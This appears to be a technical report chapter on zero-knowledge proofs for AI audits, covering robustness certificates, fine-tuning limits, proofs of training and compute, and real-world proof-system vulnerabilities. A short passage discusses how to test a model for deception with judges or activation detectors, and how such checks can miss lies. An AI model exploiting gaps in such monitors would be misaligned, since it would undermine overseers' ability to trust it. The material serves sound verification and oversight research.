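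Interval analysis covers every input in a region by running the model on ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x1 between 4 and 6 and x2 between 3 and 5. One neuron calculates max(0, x1 − x2), the other max(0, x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 3, the first neuron's value is at most 3 and the second's is at most 1. The output therefore can't exceed 4 anywhere in the region.

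For a model with hidden weights, the prover commits to bounds for every neuron, and the circuit checks that each layer's bounds follow from the previous layer's. An upper bound uses the upper end of an input's range if the weight is positive and the lower end if the weight is negative. The circuit splits each weight into a positive and a negative part to do this without revealing the sign. A range check then shows that the output's upper bound is below the claimed limit.

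The bounds serve as the witness. No single input can prove a model's robustness, although one bad input can disprove it.

In the example, the bound of 4 is too high. The true maximum is 3, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time, which interval analysis does not account for. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, accounts for it by bounding each neuron with straight lines. With d = x1 − x2, the first neuron is at most ¾(d + 1) and the second is at most ¼(3 − d). The output is their sum, so it is at most ½d + 1½, and since d is at most 3, the output is at most 3.

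PANDA, the system by Zhong and colleagues, runs CROWN outside the circuit and proves only that the resulting bounds are valid. The main difficulty is showing that a line stays above a curve across a whole range. For max(0, z), checking that the line meets the function at both ends is enough. For S-shaped functions, PANDA also checks the two points where the curve is as steep as the line, because the gap between the line and the curve can be smallest only at one of these four points.

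The largest network tested classifies handwritten digits and has 2.9 million parameters. A proof for one image took 226 seconds on one processor core, or 334 seconds with an S-shaped activation function, and checking it took 10 to 14 seconds. Running CROWN without a proof takes less than half a second. At 226 seconds per image, proving robustness around a thousand images would take about 63 core-hours.

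This is still a large improvement on FairProof, a 2024 system whose proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On FairProof's test model, which has a few dozen parameters, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66. On a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, FairProof ran for more than an hour or used up 512 GB of memory.

CROWN can't certify every robust input, because its bounds are sometimes too loose. Out of 100 inputs for each model, it certified 54 for a classifier of medical queries but only 3 for one that distinguishes human-written from robot-written text. When certification fails, the developer can't tell whether the model is fragile or the bounds are too loose.

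A successful proof shows the verifier that the model's decision is stable around one public input, for changes up to a stated size. The verifier also learns the model's architecture. The code that Zhong and colleagues tested isn't zero-knowledge, but they expect that adding zero-knowledge would slow the prover by only a small factor. The code also uses the BN254 curve, and a new system should use a different one.

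### Valid proofs of wrong bounds

CROWN's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but circuits use rounded fixed-point numbers. Suppose the output is the sum of three neurons that can each reach 0.19, and the developer claims that the output never exceeds 0.5. If the circuit rounds down to one decimal place, each bound becomes 0.1 and the total becomes 0.3, so the claim passes. The certificate is wrong, since the output can reach 0.57, but the proof is still valid because the prover followed the circuit's rounding rule.

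*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier protocols had overlooked this problem. The general remedy is to round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. In the example, each bound then becomes 0.2, the total is 0.6, and the check correctly fails. Azkaban provides operations for sums of products and for division that keep the bounds safe throughout the calculation.

Azkaban works for ordinary feed-forward networks and for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. It is up to a hundred times faster than the best previous system for individual fairness, which means that two people who differ only in a trait such as sex get the same decision.

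According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA is faster than Azkaban and has much smaller proofs, but they haven't shown that PANDA's rounding is safe. Its bounds differed from CROWN's by up to 6% at the usual precision. They report that PANDA accepted every claim that CROWN accepted, but they never tried it on claims that CROWN had rejected, where a wrong certificate would show up. For a safety claim, Azkaban's guarantee seems worth the extra proving time.

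Even with safe rounding, the certificate covers only the integer version of the model.

### Limits on fine-tuning

A developer may want to keep using old test results after a small update. The rank and size tests by Shang and colleagues, described earlier, show that an update stayed within agreed limits. Their proofs can also show that at most k weights changed. The prover commits to a bit for each weight, proves that at most k of the bits are 1, and proves that the update is zero wherever the bit is 0. A random weighted sum then confirms that the old weights plus this update give the new ones.

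Shang and colleagues tried all three tests on a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They limited changes to rank 8 in the attention matrices, to a maximum size in the feed-forward matrices, and to 200 entries in the token embedding table. The proof took 6.2 minutes on one core and is 1.7 MB. However, the prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments, so these figures don't show how long a secure version's proof would take or how large it would be.

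The test for small updates remains the weak point, and the feed-forward matrices, which contain almost half of the model's weights, rely on it. Shang and colleagues report that the test rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size. With their 40 repetitions and an error probability of 0.5%, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 times the permitted size. A random total for an update 1.5 times the permitted size exceeds this threshold only about once in 300 tries, so the test as they describe it should reject roughly one such update in eight, which doesn't fit the reported result.

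The verifier learns that the update has the permitted form, but not how it affects the model's behaviour. Limiting the size of an update also limits how far the outputs can move, but Shang and colleagues concede that the limit on outputs can be far too loose to be useful.

### The distance to frontier models

Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so the table compares the largest tested models with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. This probably understates the size gap between the tested models and the leading ones.

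| Claim | Largest model tested (parameters) | Maverick is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fine-tuning | 124 million | 3,200 |
| Local robustness (PANDA) | 2.9 million | 140,000 |
| Outputs for a test score (South and colleagues' scheme) | 1.1 million | 380,000 |
| Fair-lending gap (ZK-SR117) | 5 | 80 billion |

The test-score and fair-lending claims are easier to prove than they appear in the table, because both need only proofs of individual outputs. FlashProve can already produce these for Maverick itself, at least for short texts.

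Robustness proofs have no such shortcut. PANDA's proving time can grow with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. A plain network with ten times as many layers, each ten times as wide, would have about four billion parameters, and a proof for one input could take 100,000 times as long, or about nine months on one core. More cores would shorten the proving time, but the bounds also tend to get looser with every layer. PANDA's tests didn't include attention layers, which language models rely on.

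### Claims that nobody can check yet

A proof system needs a rule that a program can apply to the weights, such as "The model answers at least 900 of these 1,000 questions correctly." To prove "The model is not deceptive," somebody must first write down what to calculate and which results count as a pass.

One way to test a model's honesty is to put it in a thousand situations where lying would help it and compare its statements with recorded facts. Another is to have a second model judge the replies. The developer would then also commit to the judge and its instructions, and prove the outputs of both models. The proof would show only that this judge flagged fewer than, say, five of the thousand replies, and it would be valid even if the judge missed half of all lies.

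A third option is a detector that reads the model's internal activations. A simple detector is a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers, so it would add very little to the proving time. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a high sum really indicates deception. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

A claim that the model never deceives anyone is even harder to prove, because it covers every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Methods like CROWN cover a region of small numerical changes around one input, and nobody knows how to describe all deceptive conversations as such a region.

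Some requirements concern people rather than models. Uddin and colleagues tried to write the controls in American banking guidance as provable statements. They built two, for fair lending and calibration, and only specified most of the others. The guidance also requires an independent party to validate each model. A proof can show that someone with a separate signing key signed the validation report, but it can't show that the signer read it.

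## Can a developer prove how a model was trained and how much compute it took?

Researchers have proved the training of small networks and decision trees, and single fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has proved a complete training run of a large language model. The most detailed plan for such a run dates from June 2026 and would prove only a random sample of it.

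Compute thresholds are the main legal reason to want such proofs. The European threshold of 10^25 operations was still in force when Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues checked in April 2026. A 2023 American executive order set a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the European rule, like the former American one, relies on figures developers report themselves. A range proof can show that a declared figure is below the threshold, but a proof about the training would also show where that figure comes from.

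### Inside a training step

Suppose the lender with the weights 3 and 2 wants to improve its model. For an applicant with the data 4 and 5, the model gives a score of 22, but the right score was 21. One training step has three parts.

1. The forward pass calculates the score, 22, and the error, 1.
2. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which shows how strongly each weight contributed to the error. Here it is the error times the data, (4, 5).
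3. The update subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.01, the new weights are 2.96 and 1.95, and the score falls to 21.59.

A proof of the step has to cover all three parts. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a step takes about three times as many multiplications as running the model. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every weight. The prover has to carry these from step to step, and each proof must start from exactly the numbers the previous one ended with.

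Training a large model repeats the step 100,000 times or more. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that when a protocol proves the whole process, the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their protocol instead proves that the finished model is close to the best possible one. This works for simple models such as logistic regression, whose training error has a single lowest point, where the gradient is zero. The prover can calculate the gradient once, at the final weights, and show that it is nearly zero. A neural network's training error has many points where the gradient is zero, and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

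### Rounding

Training on GPUs uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. If a computer keeps three, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits long sums among many threads and can add the parts in a different order on each run. Two runs with the same data and settings can therefore end with different weights. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) concludes that floating-point training leaves no unique record for a verifier to check.

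Most systems avoid this by using fixed-point numbers, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result. But a developer can't train in floating point and then prove a fixed-point version of the same run, because small differences carry into later steps and the two sets of weights diverge. The developer has to either train in fixed point from the start or make the GPUs add in a fixed order and prove the floating-point calculation itself.

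### What researchers have proved

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023. Their system handled a logistic regression with about a thousand parameters.

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proves full training by gradient descent on a committed dataset. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. The paper's largest model, the image classifier VGG-11, has 10.1 million parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT*, each step takes 882 seconds to prove, but a verifier needs only 130 milliseconds. Proving 10,000 steps at that rate would take 102 days.

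In *zkDL* (2023), the prover starts the proof after training has finished. All the intermediate values exist by then, so the prover can check different layers and steps in parallel and combine the results. Proving one training step of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters takes less than a second for a batch of 64 examples. The first version, announced by the cryptographers' association IACR (2023), took less than a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters. The networks and machines differ too much to compare these times with Kaizen's.

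For language models, proofs of training cover only fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them. The gradient still has to pass back through every layer, so the proof covers a forward and a backward pass through the whole model. For a batch of one text, the proof took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion.

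*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which shares an author with that paper, later measured VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a step took 38 seconds for a text of 64 tokens and 253 seconds for one of 2,048 tokens, which is 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running the step without a proof. Checking took 12 to 40 seconds, although Liao and colleagues had reported less than four. Proving fine-tuning on 10,000 texts of 2,048 tokens would take the prover's GPU about 29 days.

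To prove a whole training run, a developer must prove each step and show that the steps follow one another and use the right data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to do this. The developer first commits to the dataset and the starting weights. Each step's proof then shows that the batch came from the committed data and links a hash of the state before the step to a hash of the state after it. Recursion combines all these proofs into one. A shared random seed can determine the batches, which prevents the developer from picking convenient examples. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove on two to four GPUs.

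ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues, proves full training, but only of decision trees built with XGBoost, a method that banks use to detect fraud. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Once all the trees exist, the prover can calculate every intermediate prediction and then check the trees independently. For each branching point, it shows that no other split would have been better. Proving 100 trees took 19 minutes for a dataset of 569 patients and 53 minutes for the largest dataset. ZKBoost uses a fixed-point version of XGBoost, whose accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary version's. However, the prover and verifier exchanged 52 to 154 GB of data, and the verifier has to take part in the proof, so a developer can't publish it for others to check.

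*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, tests the finished model instead of proving the training. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For example, an auditor could ask for proof of an improvement like the one *zkLLMPoT* cites, in which a model's error on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after further training on such text. The proof takes one forward pass, however long the training was. But it does not show which data or how much compute the developer used, and a developer who had stolen the weights could produce the same proof.

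| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | full training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per step |
| zkDL | training steps, which it can combine | 10 million (first version: 200 million) | under 1 s per step (first version: under 1 min) |
| VeriLoRA | one LoRA step | 13 billion | 249 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | a LoRA fine-tuning run | – | 17 to 31 s per step |
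| ZKBoost | full training of decision trees | 100 trees | 19 to 53 min in total |
| zkLLMPoT | a property of the finished model | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens |

The times for zkLLMPoT are sums of separate measurements on made-up data with the right dimensions. They leave out some operations, so a complete proof for a real model would take longer.

### A plan for whole training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the pre-training of models as large as Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The developer would make a series of commitments during the run, and an auditor would demand proofs for random parts of the run rather than for every step.

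1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a training specification. The specification describes the architecture, the optimiser, the number formats and the order of the data, and it stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
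3. During training, the GPUs calculate Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these roots in a hash chain.
4. Devices on the cables between the servers hash the traffic. Without them, the developer could invent a small, consistent training run and commit to that while the machines did something else.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain, after which the developer can't change it. Only then does the auditor reveal a random seed, which it committed to before training and which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
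6. The developer loads the stored weights for each chosen step, repeats the calculation and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the published roots.

The proof covers the floating-point calculation that the GPUs actually performed, so the GPUs must add in a fixed order. Otherwise, the repeated calculation would not match the roots. The proof also can't use sum-check, the usual shortcut for matrix multiplication, because sum-check relies on exact arithmetic. A GPU rounds after each addition, so its result isn't the exact product of the two matrices.

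The prover therefore recalculates individual entries. An entry in one of Llama's attention matrices is a sum of 16,384 products. Each multiplication and addition with rounding takes about 90 constraints, so an entry takes about 1.5 million. The matrix has 33.6 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens, and the auditor checks 4,605 of them.

Storage limits how long the auditor can wait. One copy of the weights takes up 810 GB, so keeping the last 100 steps requires 81 TB, and keeping 100,000 steps would require 81 PB. The developer can recalculate old weights from occasional checkpoints. Otherwise the auditor has to work through the run in short windows, each with its own secret seed.

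### The running compute counter

The developer can also commit in advance to a maximum number of operations. Every step proof then carries a counter,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t,

and has to show that F(t) is at most the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10^25 and the specification implies 3.8 × 10^20 operations per step. (Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so this corresponds to 100,000 steps.) After step 26,315 the counter is just below the maximum. Step 26,316 would take it over, so the developer could not produce a valid proof for that step.

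The counter adds up the operations that the specification implies, so a developer could try to cheat by doing more computation than the specification describes. If the model has extra layers or larger matrices, its weights and intermediate values won't match the specification. If the run has extra steps, the devices on the cables will count more exchanges between servers than there are entries in the hash chain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the checks for a compute limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

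They also include a check for undeclared training data. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half the examples are missing from the dataset's Merkle tree, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. However, extra data only increases compute if there are more steps or larger batches.

Their design makes the counter public, which would reveal the figure a developer may want to keep secret. The proof could instead contain a commitment to the counter and show that the hidden total is below the maximum.

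### What the samples can miss

As with sampled requests, if a share f of the entries is wrong, k random checks find no wrong entry with probability (1 − f)^k. For f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is 8 × 10^−21, so the 10^−20 that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give is correct. But the probability of missing every wrong entry rises quickly as f gets smaller.

| Share of wrong entries | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
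|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10^−21 |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 95% |

Bringing the chance of missing a 0.1% deviation back down to 10^−20 would take 46,052 samples and about ten times as much proving. It is an open question how small a deviation could still be useful to a cheating developer.

These figures also apply only to the values the auditor chooses to check. To catch errors across a whole run, the auditor must first pick steps that contain them. If 1% of the steps are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 steps misses them all with a probability of 4.3 × 10^−5, which is far higher than 10^−20. If only one step in 100,000 is wrong, the sample misses it 99% of the time.

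A developer may need to fake only one step to cheat. It could secretly train a second model of the same shape with far more compute, then swap in those weights between two steps. All later steps would be correct, so only a check of that one update would reveal the swap. Proving every update would catch it, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat that as a possible upgrade with its own drawbacks.

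### Ten per cent or 500,000-fold?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the developer's overhead at 2% to 10% of the training cost. They contrast this with an estimate of about 500,000-fold, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. For a $100 million training run, a 500,000-fold overhead would come to $50 trillion.

The 500,000-fold and 2% to 10% figures describe different designs. The first is for existing methods, which prove the training calculation itself. The second is mainly the slowdown during training. Adding in a fixed order slows training by 1.6% to 8.2%, and the Merkle roots slow it by 0.5% to 1.5%. The proofs are a separate cost, which is low because the auditor asks for so few. The suggested programme of 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or a few layers and 10 checks of full steps costs $326,000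 in total. A full-step proof costs about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

The cheap programme also doesn't provide the run-level guarantee of 4.3 × 10^−5. That requires checking 1,000 steps thoroughly, which would cost $14 million and more than double the overhead.

Even $14,000 for a full step seems too low, because the estimate assumes 2,048 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Llama's run covered about 16 trillion tokens, or 156 million per step if there were 100,000 steps. Each entry in the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over all the tokens in a step. Checking 4,605 such entries for every matrix would take about 2,000 times as many constraints as the whole proof in the estimate. The auditor could check a sample of partial sums instead, but could then also miss errors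 in the partial sums left out of the sample.

Most of the plan's other figures are projections too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of a fixed order on eight GPUs with a model of 7 billion parameters. But large clusters also split single layers across the GPUs in a server, and existing fixed-order settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth for that kind of traffic. The number of constraints per multiplication and the proving speed are assumptions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a somewhat similar system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning, which slowed training by 11% to 36%.

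Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years. One obstacle is that nobody has built an open, formally verified device that can hash network traffic at 400 gigabits per second. Another is that there is no standard way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model.

### Backpropagation at a million parameters

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call a proof of backpropagation, the usual algorithm for the backward pass, the riskiest part of the plan. Such proofs have been demonstrated for models with more than a million parameters, although they write in one place that none has. zkDL reported proofs of training steps for 200 million parameters in 2023, and Kaizen proved full gradient descent for 10.1 million in 2024. ZkAudit, the audit system mentioned earlier, proved training steps for an image classifier with 3.5 million. VeriLoRA's backward pass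 runs through models with billions of parameters, though it updates only the small added matrices.

Elsewhere they claim more narrowly that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic. None of these systems is a counterexample, because they all use integers or fixed-point numbers, and all except VeriLoRA work with other kinds of models. The plan depends on such a floating-point proof, so the risk remains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if the proof turned out to be infeasible.

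### What the plan leaves out

The plan covers the pre-training of dense models. Many large models, including Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, now use a mixture-of-experts architecture instead. Their routers assign tokens to experts during training, so the specification can't fix the calculation in advance. The developer would have to commit to these assignments at every step and prove them correct, including how the routers broke ties.

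Reinforcement learning is also missing. In this kind of training, the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks, and a reward determines how its weights change. A proof would have to cover the model's attempts, their random seeds and how the reward was calculated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can check the answers. If the reward comes from a second trained model, the developer would have to commit to that model and verify its training as well.

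The plan doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, where different parties may control the cables. It also doesn't cover traffic between GPUs inside one server, which the devices on the cables can't detect.

Hardware faults can make an honest developer look dishonest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected calculation errors in a training run the size of Llama's. With 1,000 errors spread over 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 steps would include about ten faulty ones. When the developer repeats such a step without the fault, the result no longer matches the published root. The auditor must then decide whether a hardware fault or an attempt to cheat caused the mismatch, and no statistical test for this exists yet.

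These omissions matter because the legal compute thresholds apply to cumulative compute. A verified counter for pre-training would cover only part of that total. The developer would still have to declare the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later stages, and a regulator would have to trust those figures.

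## How can a proof of a false statement be accepted?

Software can accept a proof of a false statement even when cryptographers have proven that the protocol it runs is sound. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 security flaws that auditors and researchers had reported in zkSNARK systems between 2018 and 2024. Only three leaked secret data, while 124 allowed a prover to convince a verifier of something false. When the claim is about an AI model, the developer is best placed to exploit these flaws, and may also have written the software.

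### Faulty setups

In systems with a trusted setup, anyone who keeps the secret numbers used in the setup can forge proofs. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zkSNARKs to hide payments, therefore split the secret among several people when it launched in 2016. The split was meant to ensure that a forger would need every share, but a flaw in the setup made it possible to forge proofs without any of them.

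Zcash followed a published procedure that mistakenly produced extra group elements that no honest prover needs. A cheating prover could use them to bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. According to Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019), Zcash's software did not use these elements, but the public record of the ceremony contained them.

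Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, discovered the mistake in March 2018. Experts, including one who found a different error in the same paper in 2015, had overlooked it for years. The scheme had no security proof of its own, and its designers relied mainly on the proof for a similar, older scheme.

Announcing the flaw would have invited counterfeiting, so the company deleted the ceremony record and pretended it was an accident. It switched to Groth16 that October. Fortune (2019) reports that a core group of four kept the secret, and the public learned of it only in February 2019. The company found no sign of counterfeit coins, but its main check was that the hidden pool never paid out more than people had put in. A forger who took less than the pool contained would have gone unnoticed.

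Ceremonies with more participants give better protection against leaked secrets. If each participant had a 50% chance of leaking a share, a group of six would leak all its shares one time in 64, and a group of twenty about one time in a million. But all participants follow the same instructions, so adding more would not have prevented the mistake at Zcash. A correct security proof for the exact scheme would have exposed the mistake, although the company's own attempt at a proof did not.

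Developers can also leave out part of the setup. In February 2026, someone drained about $5,000 from a privacy pool called Veil. Its developers had skipped the second phase of the Groth16 ceremony, which let anyone who noticed forge proofs without a witness. zkSecurity calls this the first known malicious attack on a live zero-knowledge protocol. A few days later, the same fault turned up in Foom, a lottery much larger than Veil. zkSecurity says friendly hackers took Foom's money before thieves could, although some websites reported an attack. A regulator should check that the verification key came from a complete ceremony before accepting any Groth16 proofs.

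### Values missing from the hash

Bulletproofs need no trusted setup, but a published Bulletproof relies on the Fiat–Shamir transform, which is unsafe if the software leaves a required value out of the hash.

In 2022, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed omissions of this kind in seven software projects, including SnarkJS and gnark, two popular zkSNARK tools. The firm's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* traces the Bulletproofs cases to the original paper, in which Bünz and colleagues recommended computing the hash without the commitment itself. This let a cheating prover make the proof first and fit a commitment to it afterwards. Bünz and colleagues have since corrected the paper.

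A forger can't choose the number in such a commitment. The number comes out random and is almost certainly far outside the range. It would help if developers had to publish their commitments early and the regulator then issued a random number that the software also had to hash. Early publication alone would not prevent the forgery, because a developer could prepare the false proof beforehand.

Trail of Bits mostly blames poor guidance. Papers typically describe a conversation between prover and verifier, then mention in passing that the Fiat–Shamir transform can replace it. The PLONK paper told programmers to hash the "transcript" without listing what belongs in it. The remedy is to hash every public value in the statement and every one the prover computes along the way. Published test cases would also help, since software that hashes the wrong values would fail them.

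A year later, Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) reported 36 faulty implementations across 12 proof systems. They developed new attacks on four of these systems, including Bulletproofs and PLONK, and showed that one fault could have allowed someone to create unlimited money in a private blockchain.

Programmers have continued to make this mistake. Solana, another blockchain, has a feature for payments with hidden amounts. In April 2025, a researcher reported that the program that checks the proofs left some values out of the hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, an attacker could have created unlimited tokens, even though the program had passed an earlier audit. Within two days, engineers distributed a patch for this fault and another for a similar one elsewhere in the code.

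In June, a researcher at zkSecurity found another omission. It affected proofs that show one of two claims is true without revealing which. In such proofs, as zkSecurity explains, the prover supplies part of the challenge, and the program had not hashed that part. This time the engineers switched off confidential transfers the next day and disabled the whole proof-checking program a week later. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) reports no known exploit, and hardly anyone was using the feature.

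Splitting the checks between programs creates another risk. zkSecurity's audit *Solana Confidential Transfers* found that the proof library was unsafe on its own because other programs performed some of the necessary checks. A company that copied only the library into a system for AI audits would lose those checks.

### What the transform can guarantee

Even correct hashing doesn't give an unconditional guarantee, because the security argument treats the hash function as perfectly random. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that applies sum-check to a circuit one layer at a time. The paper shows how to construct, for any hash function the system uses, a circuit for which the system accepts a proof of a false statement.

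They also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, there is a second circuit that computes exactly the same function but has a proof of that output that the verifier will accept. Suppose the lender's circuit correctly gives an applicant a score of 22. The second circuit would also give 22, but the lender could use it to prove that the score was 90. The attack works because the second circuit computes the hash function and can therefore compute the challenge in advance.

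Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* expects no practical attacks, because the circuits involved are highly contrived. That seems right if a regulator or an open project writes the circuit. It is less reassuring if the developer supplies it, since an auditor who only compared outputs would find nothing wrong. The auditor should at least read the source code and compile the circuit independently.

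### Missing constraints

Most of the flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected were in circuits. They counted 99 there, of which 95 were missing or insufficient constraints.

If the lender's circuit lacked the constraint that forces b1 to be a bit, the lender could set b1 to −2, and a score of 17 would pass as "at least 20". The lender's tests would not reveal the problem, because honest software always sets b1 to 0 or 1.

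In 32 of the 95 cases, programmers had translated the intended logic into constraints incorrectly. In 25, they had not restricted the inputs, and in 14, the software calculated a value correctly but no constraint enforced it. These numbers partly reflect what auditors look for, because 101 of the 141 reports came from audits. Many of the flaws had no demonstrated exploit.

The most serious case from 2026 again concerns Zcash. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, describes a flaw in the circuit for Orchard, one of Zcash's pools of hidden coins. The flaw had been there since the pool opened in May 2022. Hornby, a researcher hired to look for such flaws, found it on 29 May 2026 using Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before.

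Part of the circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number in a long series of steps. The constraints ensured that every step used the same point, but not that it was the correct one. This omission would have let a cheating prover spend the same coins repeatedly. GitHub Advisory Database's *Zebra* (2026) rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

Nobody can determine from the proofs whether anyone exploited the flaw, because zero knowledge makes a false payment look like an honest one. Wilcox and colleagues think exploitation is unlikely, since few people could have found the flaw. Zcash also limits the possible damage by not allowing more coins to leave a pool than have entered it. An emergency update blocked all Orchard payments on 1 June. The corrected circuit had a new verification key, so the whole network had to switch to new software two days later.

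Claims about AI models have no equivalent of the limit on withdrawals. If someone found a missing constraint in a fairness circuit after four years, the regulator couldn't tell which of the old proofs were for false claims, but it could ask for new proofs of all the claims. A developer that still has the committed weights and data can prove the same claims with the corrected circuit, which is a good reason to require developers to keep them.

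Standard components can have the same problem. After the discovery, zkSecurity audited Orchard and the parts of the Halo 2 library it uses, and found no further flaw that affected the live system. But zkSecurity noted that the library's SHA-256 circuit, which Orchard does not use, is known to have serious soundness problems. A developer who used that circuit to check a hash of its weights might be able to prove claims about a different model.

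### Broken assumptions

Flawless software also fails if the mathematical problem its security relies on becomes easy to solve. A quantum computer that could find discrete logarithms would break the binding property of Pedersen commitments, though not their hiding property.

Google Quantum AI estimated in March 2026 that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve within minutes. No machine at the time had close to 500,000. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December may matter sooner, if they allow attacks on widely used curves with ordinary computers.

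Factoring records matter for range proofs that calculate modulo a product of two secret primes. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, Eric Lu raised it to 862 bits and Stephen Weis to 896, both using AI agents that adapted existing software to run on GPUs. Weis considers 1,024-bit numbers vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets. These range proofs use 600-digit numbers (about 2,000 bits), which are much harder to factor, but a commitment that has to last for decades should not depend on them.

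Hash-based proofs avoid both problems, but many of them rely on conjectures about proximity gaps. To save work, a prover uses a random challenge to combine many lists of values into one. If one of the lists is far from every low-degree polynomial, the combined list should almost always be far from them too. Mathematicians have proved this up to a certain distance. Designers assumed that it also held at much larger distances, but researchers disproved the strongest versions of that assumption in 2025.

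Proofs that a regulator received and dated before a new attack remain trustworthy, but developers will want to prove new claims about old commitments. While a Pedersen commitment is still binding, the developer can publish a hash-based commitment to the same figure and prove that the two match. If the developer makes that proof after someone can compute the logarithms, it is no longer evidence that the figures match.

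### What a machine-checked proof covers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. A soundness proof checked this way can rule out mistakes like the one in Zcash's setup, if the theorem expresses the intended soundness property and applies to the protocol actually used.

Succinct tried using Claude to formally verify VEIL, a method that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems and is unrelated to the privacy pool Veil. VEIL's security rests on about thirty pages of new mathematics that had not been peer reviewed. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports that Claude wrote most of the Lean proofs on its own. The human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas ten times as long is common.

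The exercise uncovered an error. The paper claimed perfect zero knowledge for one of its protocols, but the protocol allows a tiny statistical difference between real and simulated records. Dalal says this makes no practical difference.

Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended, and most of the human effort in Dalal's work went into checking this. Claude repeatedly confused "for every verifier there is a simulator" with "there is one simulator for every verifier", which differ in the same way as "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother". It also defined cheating provers that could remember less than a real one, so a theorem about them would not have covered stronger attackers. Dalal recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

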